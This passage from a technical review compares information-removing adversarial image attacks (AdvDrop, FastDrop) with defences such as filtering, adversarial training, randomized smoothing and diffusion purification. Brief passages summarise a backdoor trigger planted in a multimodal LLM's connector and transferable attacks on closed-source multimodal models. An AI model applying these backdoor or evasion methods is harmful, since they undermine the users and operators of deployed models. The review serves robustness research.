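FastDrop did worse than HSJA and both versions of GeoDA under the median filter, and about as well as they did with 4-bit colour. Under pixel deflection, it did better than two of those three attacks. Mou and colleagues claim only that FastDrop is as strong as its rivals against traditional defences. Pixel deflection cut FastDrop's success to less than half, while AdvDrop kept 95.65% in its own test. Both attacks remove information, so removal can't be what made AdvDrop so resistant. FastDrop stops deleting information once the label changes, which leaves many of its images close to the decision boundary.

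Against JPEG compression, FastDrop performed fairly steadily but was not always the best attack. Its success was lowest at a JPEG quality of around 40. It rose at higher qualities because JPEG preserves more of the attack, and at lower qualities because the compression itself damages the picture enough to cause errors.

FastDrop had its best result, 96.7%, against TWIS, which detects suspicious images instead of cleaning them. The other attacks scored between 83.7% and 89.8%. But BOA scored higher against TWIS (83.7%) than with no defence (67.4%), which would be strange for a detector, so the TWIS figures may count only examples that had already fooled the network.

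The paper doesn't say whether the attackers sent their queries through the filters. HSJA's 99.7% success with 4-bit colour suggests they did, because HSJA leaves its images right beside the boundary. In the AdvDrop test, DeepFool and C&W images that close to the boundary lost most of their success even with the milder 6-bit rounding. The JPEG results suggest the attackers didn't query through the filters, because HSJA and GeoDA succeeded more often as quality fell, while attackers who could see the filtered label should have succeeded at nearly every quality. This matters because an attacker who queries through a filter is already adapting to it.

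### Attackers who adapt to the filter

An additive attacker who knows the filter can include it in the search:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,g(x+\delta),\,y)$$

Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so following the gradient through JPEG or bit-depth reduction gets nowhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018, as *DRIFT* (2025) recounts, that an attacker can get around this by running the real filter to obtain the network's answer and substituting a simple function when computing the gradient. The simplest choice is to pretend that the filter leaves the image unchanged:

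$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

An attacker facing a random filter such as pixel deflection averages the gradient over many runs of the filter to find a disturbance that works on most of them.

Räber and colleagues measured how much these methods help against JPEG. The table gives a ResNet50's accuracy under attackers with increasingly good substitutes for JPEG's gradient:

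| Attacker | Limit of 4/255 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, unaware of JPEG | 65.68% | 60.76% |
| Pretends JPEG changes nothing | 18.70% | 10.01% |
| Uses a smooth version of JPEG | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Uses a network trained to imitate JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% |

With 400 steps instead of ten, the smooth version was enough to cut accuracy to 1.44% at a limit of just 2/255, on a sample of 5,000 photographs. *DRIFT* also reports accuracy close to zero for JPEG on all four networks tested, and for BaRT, a defence that applies random transformations. Attackers who know that JPEG is in use can therefore get past it with added noise, without removing information.

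Hyperprior, one of the learned compressors in the same study, shows how misleading a test can be when the attack isn't adapted to the defence. Under PGD that computed gradients through the compressor, accuracy was 78.84%, about the same as with no attack. Replacing those gradients with random numbers made little difference, so the gradients had contained almost no useful information. When the attacker used a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

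Räber and colleagues had more success with compressors that generate plausible fine texture when they reconstruct an image. For one of these, CRDR, accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255 was 34.50% with the realistic setting and 16.30% without it, each under the strongest attack they tried. Running PGD for 400 steps on a sample reduced these figures to 19.22% and 7.68%. Generating texture might also compensate for the information AdvDrop removes, but these experiments used only additive attacks.

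Adapting an attack to the defence has a similar effect against models that combine images and language. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studies an attacker who has also planted a hidden trigger in the component that links a model's image reader to its language model. Reducing colour depth to 4 bits cut the attack's success rate to 0.0%, and adapting to the filter restored it to 99.0%. Adapted attacks against JPEG compression succeeded 82.5% to 93.0% of the time. The planted trigger makes this attacker far more powerful than AdvDrop's, so the success rates aren't comparable, but the attacker again got past the rounding by substituting a simple gradient.

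Attacks made without access to the model can also survive cleaning. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) cleaned attacked images with each of six methods, including JPEG at quality 75, 4-bit colour and a 3×3 median filter, and sent them to six commercial multimodal models. Its attack reached its target 68.8% of the time on average, and 77.8% with 4-bit colour. The best competing attack averaged 49.5%.

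Duan and colleagues didn't adapt AdvDrop to any of the filters, but this would be straightforward to try. AdvDrop already computes gradients through a smooth version of JPEG-like rounding, so an attacker could add a second such stage to represent the defender's compression. FastDrop needs no change against a service that filters every upload, because the labels it receives already reflect the filter's effect.

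## Tests of adversarial training and generative purification

Instead of filtering images, which leaves the classifier unchanged, a defender with more computing power can retrain the classifier on attacked images or use a generative model to rebuild each image before classifying it. Retraining usually prepares a classifier for added noise of a limited size, so how well it works against a removal attack depends mainly on how much the attack changes the image.

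### Training against the worst disturbance

Adversarial training puts one search inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner search is an ordinary additive attack with the weights $\theta$ fixed. The outer search then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Training repeats both steps for each new batch of photographs.

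Finding the true maximum would take far too long, so training uses the best disturbance an attack can find. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, recounts that early versions used a fast, approximate attack. The trained networks withstood that attack but failed against others that used more computation. Training on a stronger attack such as PGD worked better, though the networks were still robust only within the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

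Beyond the limit, robustness fades gradually. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained copies of a convolutional network with different limits, then attacked each copy through its own gradients. The table gives accuracy under attack, with limits in brightness levels:

| Training limit | Attack limit 2 | Attack limit 4 | Attack limit 6 | Attack limit 8 |
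|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 2.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 81.77% | 62.12% | 39.50% | 22.08% |
| 4 | 82.67% | 70.87% | 56.25% | 41.20% |
| 8 | 79.19% | 71.81% | 62.91% | 53.72% |
| 12 | 71.20% | 66.20% | 60.54% | 54.67% |

The network trained with a limit of 4 loses almost 30 points when the attacker's limit doubles, but it still does far better than the undefended one. Raising the training limit from 8 to 12 gains only one point against attacks of size 8 and loses eight against attacks of size 2. A defender therefore can't deal with larger changes just by training with a very large limit.

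### A guarantee within a radius

Adversarial training provides evidence of robustness but no proof, since a better attack may find a disturbance that the training missed. Certified smoothing does provide a proof for the random smoothing described earlier, in which a new classifier $g$ gives the commonest label that $f$ assigns to noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k P\big(f(x+\eta)=k\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

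Suppose the commonest label has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then $g$ gives the same label to every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small move can carry only a limited share of the cloud across the boundary between two labels. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the original label keeps its majority until the image has moved by $R$.

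With $\sigma=0.25$ on the 0-to-1 scale and $p=0.99$, the radius is 0.58. Over a 224 × 224 colour image, that is a root-mean-square change of only 0.4 of a brightness level. The defender also has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is above about 0.933, which reduces the radius to 0.375.

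The AdvAD comparison used 100 copies at this noise level. AdvDrop's images were about sixteen times that distance from their originals, yet most of the attacks failed. Smoothing can evidently work at distances well beyond those at which a defender can prove it works.

### Why the method of alteration doesn't matter

The proof depends only on the distance between the two images. If an image that has lost detail lies within the radius, the guarantee covers the difference $x'-x$. The same reasoning applies to adversarial training, as far as the training has succeeded. If a removal attack fools the network while staying within the limit, an additive attack could have made the same image, so the training has failed to protect against additive attacks.

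A removal attack can therefore succeed against a norm-based guarantee only by moving the image outside the guaranteed radius $R$. Since the Fourier transform preserves $\ell_2$ distance up to a constant, the guarantee also covers the deletion of waves up to a fixed total size. If all the waves above some frequency have a combined $\ell_2$ size below $R$, deleting any selection of them will not change the label.

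In the ImageNet test by Chen and colleagues, AdvDrop changed pixel values by up to about 18 levels out of 255, which exceeds the limit of 4 commonly used in adversarial training for ImageNet. AdvINN's largest change was about 7 levels, which is over a limit of 4 but within a limit of 8. A network trained successfully with a limit of 8 should resist AdvINN as well as it resists PGD, even though AdvINN's images have lost detail.

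The largest change doesn't show how much of the picture exceeds the limit. AdvDrop's root-mean-square change in the same test was about 2.8 levels, so on average at least half the pixel values must have changed by less than 4 levels. An experimenter could trim every larger change to 4 levels and test the trimmed images on an adversarially trained network. If they fooled it nearly as often as the untrimmed ones, the size of AdvDrop's changes wouldn't explain its success.

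Such a test would need images made for the robust network, but Duan and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet50 on images made for a different network.

Training against added noise may also give some protection when removing information changes the image more than any disturbance used in training. If an attacker can easily overwrite a faint texture by adding noise, adversarial training trains the network not to rely on that texture, so deleting it should do little harm.

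### FastDrop's distortion on a robust network

Mou and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet50 directly. FastDrop received the defended network's own labels, so it could keep deleting detail until that network failed:

| ResNet50 | Success | Average queries | Median $\ell_2$ | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 13.7 | 15.0 | 9.9 levels |
| Adversarially trained | 100.0% | 43.4 | 25.1 | 16.5 levels |

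FastDrop has no upper limit on distortion, so its success rate does not reflect the effect of the training. Against a more robust network, the attacker has to delete more before the label changes, so distortion is more informative. The median distortion rose by two thirds. In a deletion attack, the energy of the deleted waves is proportional to the square of the distortion, so the attacker had to delete about 2.8 times as much energy.

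With a distortion of 25.1, these images lie well outside the network's training limit, so FastDrop's success doesn't contradict what adversarial training is supposed to achieve. Mou and colleagues don't state the limit, but the network comes from the library by Engstrom and colleagues, where the loosest limit for ImageNet is a change of 8/255 per value. Changing all 150,528 values by that much produces an $\ell_2$ distance of only 12.2.

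Additive attacks were less effective against this network. HSJA also succeeded every time, but its median distortion was still 30.8 after 3,216 queries, so FastDrop distorted the images less with about 1/74 as many queries. Both versions of GeoDA were still close to their starting distortions after 3,000 queries. BOA succeeded on 23.6% of the images, with an average of 773.3 queries.

BOA's rate is so low that the researchers must have left out photographs the networks already misclassified, or counted only changes of label. Every adversarially trained network in the library misclassifies more than a third of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so counting those mistakes would have given BOA a higher rate.

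FastDrop's advantage here is over attacks that use only the network's predicted labels. An attacker with access to the network's gradients could probably fool it with much less distortion, whether by adding or removing detail.

### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

The common version of purification uses a diffusion model to rebuild the picture. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, follow a method called DiffPure, which has two stages. The first adds noise to the received image $x(0)$ up to a chosen time $t^*$:

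$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,x(0)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The number $\alpha_{t^*}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows, so a later time leaves less of the image and more noise. In the second stage, the diffusion model removes the noise in small steps. At each step it estimates the most plausible slightly cleaner image, based on the photographs it was trained on. The classifier then labels the result.

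Amerehi and Healy set $t^*$ to 0.15. With the noise schedule common for such models, this is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 66 brightness levels. Noise that strong hides a disturbance of 4 levels, along with much of the photograph's real texture. Coarse shapes remain detectable, and the model fills in fine detail that usually goes with them.

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. When an attack has removed detail, this may work better than a filter such as JPEG compression. The filter can't restore the feather texture on a goldfinch, but a diffusion model has learned what feathers look like and may be able to fill it in. The added noise also hides many of the small differences between the original photograph and the coarsened one, so the model may rebuild similar pictures from both.

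However, the rebuilt texture is a guess. The model may give a coarsened image of a goldfinch the markings of another small yellow bird, and a classifier that correctly identifies the rebuilt bird would then name the wrong species. Adding more noise makes this more likely, because it leaves the model less of the original picture to work from.

The model may also fail to restore missing detail. Many natural photographs are slightly out of focus, so a smoothly blurred bird can already look plausible. AdvDrop's block edges are less natural and should be easier for the model to detect as damage.

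### Purification against frequency attacks

Amerehi and Healy introduced their study with AdvDrop and AdvINN but tested neither. Their attacks alter an image's Fourier magnitude $M$ (the amplitude of each wave), its phase $\varphi$, its pixels, or a combination of these:

$$x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\Big(\max(0,\,M\odot\delta_{mag})\,e^{i(\varphi+\delta_{phase})}\Big)+\delta_{pixel}$$

They then clip the pixel values to the valid range. Multiplying a magnitude by 0 deletes the wave, as FastDrop does, and multiplying by 0.5 weakens it. But the magnitude attack may also use multipliers above 1, which strengthen waves, so it isn't a pure removal attack. The phase attack moves waves without removing any.

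The attack has no fixed limit on distortion, but its objective combines raising the classifier's loss with a heavy penalty on $\ell_2$ distance from the original. As printed, minimising the formula would lower the classifier's loss, contrary to the stated aim, so a sign is probably wrong. The search runs for up to 1,000 updates and stops early if five in a row bring no improvement.

The researchers attacked three ImageNet classifiers, using three sets of 512 photographs for the main results. They also compared purification with adversarial training at a limit of 4/255. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50:

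| Attack | Standard network | With purification | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.69% | 70.08% | 63.86% |
| Pixel | 1.17% | 64.29% | 29.49% |
| Magnitude | 12.96% | 67.06% | 48.05% |
| Phase | 12.73% | 67.02% | 49.61% |
| Magnitude and phase | 9.70% | 65.27% | 41.02% |
| All three | 1.04% | 64.26% | 29.49% |

(The last column comes from a separate comparison, so small differences between columns may reflect different photographs.)

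After purification, accuracy under the magnitude attack was only 3 percentage points lower than on purified photographs that had not been attacked. Results were similar for the two other classifiers, both vision transformers. Purification raised accuracy under the magnitude attack from 1.89% to 74.71% for ViT-B-16 and from 0.00% to 77.34% for Swin-B.

Purification lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs by 6.6 points for ResNet-50, 4.5 for ViT-B-16 and just under 6 for Swin-B. Amerehi and Healy point out that a defender doesn't know which images are clean, and so has to purify all of them and accept this loss. Adversarial training lowered accuracy more. In a direct comparison on ResNet-50, it lost about 12 points and purification lost 5.

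Adding less noise reduced ResNet-50's loss of accuracy on clean photographs but also weakened the defence. With $t^*$ at 0.1, the loss was 5.1 points, and average accuracy under the five attacks was 63.4%, compared with 65.6% at the default setting.

These attackers apparently didn't know about the purifier. Their loss uses only the classifier's probabilities, and the same images almost completely defeat the classifier without purification, as one would expect if the researchers had made them to fool the classifier alone. The paper mentions software that can compute gradients through the purification but describes no attack that uses them.

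In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a fair test of a defence requires an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is completely specified and takes advantage of knowing it. Amerehi and Healy's results show that purification removes the effect of attacks made for an undefended classifier, including some that weaken frequencies, but they don't show how it would cope with an adaptive attack.

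AdvINN's comparison at similar FID scores tested AdvDrop against NRP, an older generative purifier. AdvINN withstood NRP better than most of its rivals, but not as well as SSAH. The attackers didn't adapt to NRP, so the comparison is only weak evidence on whether removing information has an advantage.

### Estimating the transformation along with the picture

DiffPure assumes that the received image is a photograph plus something unwanted. NAPPure, the method by Nan and colleagues described earlier, instead estimates the original image and the attack's parameters together. These parameters are the grid of averaging weights for a blur, or the distance and direction each pixel moved for a distortion.

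NAPPure's first estimate of the original is the received image, which amounts to assuming that no attack took place. It then alternates between updating the image and updating the parameters. If the attack only adds noise, no disturbance is favoured over another, and any size limit has no effect, the method reduces to searching for a more plausible image, as an earlier purifier called LM does.

The researchers tested blur, a pasted patch, distortion and added noise. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. Blur is the closest of the four to a removal attack:

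| Defence under the blur attack | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.42% | 9.57% | 11.33% |
| Adversarial training on blur | 61.72% | 20.11% | not reported |
| LM | 53.32% | 60.16% | 12.11% |
| DiffPure | 61.52% | 59.38% | 20.83% |
| NAPPure, attack type known | 86.91% | 66.40% | 21.48% |
| NAPPure-joint, four possible types | 76.17% | 60.54% | not reported |

Specifying that the attack was a blur gave NAPPure a 25-point lead over DiffPure on traffic signs, but a lead of less than one point on ImageNet, or about three photographs out of 512. NAPPure's average lead of about 8 points on ImageNet comes mainly from its results against distortion and added noise.

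The ImageNet blur can strengthen fine detail as well as remove it, so it isn't a pure removal attack. For the small photographs, the blur uses a 5 × 5 grid of weights that all start at 0.04 and can change by at most 0.025. Every weight stays positive, so the blur can't strengthen fine detail relative to the overall brightness. The ImageNet blur uses a 15 × 15 grid with the same permitted change, but its weights start at only 0.0044, so many can become negative. Within the stated limits, an attacker could make a one-pixel checkerboard more than five times as strong, which may be one reason why the ImageNet accuracies are so low.

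NAPPure also did better than DiffPure on the other attacks, especially on traffic signs. Its accuracy there was 74.22% against the patch, compared with 46.29% for DiffPure, and 51.37% against distortion, compared with 21.88%. Against added noise, it reached 83.20%. On unattacked traffic signs, its accuracy was less than 2 points below the original classifier's.

The test helps the standard version of NAPPure in two ways. It is given the type of attack, and the researchers chose its settings for each experiment by picking those that worked best on attacked validation images. NAPPure-joint is told only that the attack is one of four types, and it averaged 59.29% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 73.93% for the standard version. When the attacker combined weaker forms of all four types, however, NAPPure-joint reached 54.49% and the standard version 37.10%.

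Nan and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box attacks on each defence, so the attacker should have known about the purifier, but they don't explain how they computed gradients through it. This matters because NAPPure can take 500 rounds of updates, each with fresh random noise, and an attack with poor gradients would make the defence look stronger than it is.

Their results for DiffPure suggest that the attacker's knowledge of the defence matters. A ResNet-50 behind DiffPure was 46.88% accurate on ImageNet photographs with added noise of up to 4 levels, while Amerehi and Healy's purified ResNet-50 was 64.29% accurate under their pixel attack. Both defended networks were about 70% accurate on clean photographs. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the whole 17-point gap can't be attributed to adaptation to the defence.

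Nan and colleagues didn't try a version of NAPPure for AdvDrop, which would take a quantization table as its parameters. If one table served the whole image, rounding would cluster the coefficients at each frequency around multiples of a common step, and the defender could estimate the step from the gaps between clusters. With a separate table for each block, each step would affect only one coefficient and leave no such pattern. Even with the exact table, the diffusion model would have to guess the original image.

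### Training on removal and on unfamiliar attacks

A defender could also train a network against a removal attack, searching over quantization tables or deleted frequencies instead of disturbances. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Mou and colleagues did this with their own attacks. The closest test is Nan and colleagues' network trained on blur. On CIFAR-10, the training raised accuracy under blur only from 9.57% to 20.11%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 96.68% to 78.32%.

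That network may be a weak example of adversarial training. The same paper's version for added noise kept 35.35% accuracy against changes of up to 8 levels. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, a network trained and attacked with the same limit kept 53.72%, though it may not have used the same photographs. Training on removal could therefore still work, despite this network's failure on blur. In the Fourier experiments described earlier, retraining on filtered photographs, without any attacker, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

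Other defenders try to prepare a network for attacks that it hasn't seen. Amerehi and Healy list several approaches:

- train on several kinds of disturbance, or on whichever is worst for each image;
- make disturbances in a generative model's internal description of an image as well as in its pixels;
- limit how much the network's internal features vary under the attacks used in training;
- teach the network to become less confident as disturbances grow.

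*Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents MID, a method that simulates unfamiliar attacks during training. It uses a small pool of additive attacks (PGD and a related attack called MIM). In each round, MID holds one attack back, updates a temporary copy of the network using the others, and tests that copy on the held-back attack. It then updates the real network using the losses from both steps. MID also trains the network to produce the same internal features for an attacked image as a fixed "teacher" network produces for the original.

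MID is one of the few defences that researchers have tested on AdvDrop without training on it. Zhang and colleagues included AdvDrop among six further attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and report that MID did better than the defences they compared it with. However, all three datasets contain small photographs, and AdvDrop badly damaged small photographs in Chen and colleagues' test.

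It is also doubtful that the attacks used to test MID targeted the defended network. The paper says in one place that its white-box attacks targeted that network, but in another that the test images were generated using the teacher network and stayed fixed. The results fit the second description better. On CIFAR-10, MID correctly labelled 69.88% of untargeted PGD images, compared with 64.48% of unaltered photographs. A working attack on the defended network should have lowered its accuracy. MID's success against unfamiliar attacks may therefore mainly show that images made to attack one network transfer poorly to another.

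Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend running many attacks on a defence and keeping the most successful one for each image. This would also be a good way to test whether removing information works on images where adding noise fails. The tester would run several strong additive attacks and AdvDrop directly on the defended network at the same distortion, then count the photographs on which only AdvDrop succeeded. If there were hardly any, a defence that stopped the additive attacks would stop AdvDrop too.

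A defender can have a guarantee against pure deletion that doesn't depend on a norm. Suppose the defender deletes a fixed set of high frequencies from every image and trains the classifier on the result. An attacker who deletes any of those frequencies only removes what the defender would have deleted anyway, so the classifier receives the same image, apart from small errors from rounding and clipping pixel values.

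This defence might reduce accuracy only slightly. In the Fourier experiments, a small network lost about one point of accuracy when retrained on only the frequencies up to 65. The exact loss might differ for a defence against FastDrop, because its square rings don't quite match the frequency bands in those experiments. FastDrop would have to delete coarser and more visible waves to fool such a classifier. The guarantee wouldn't cover AdvDrop, which can also coarsen the low frequencies that the defender keeps.
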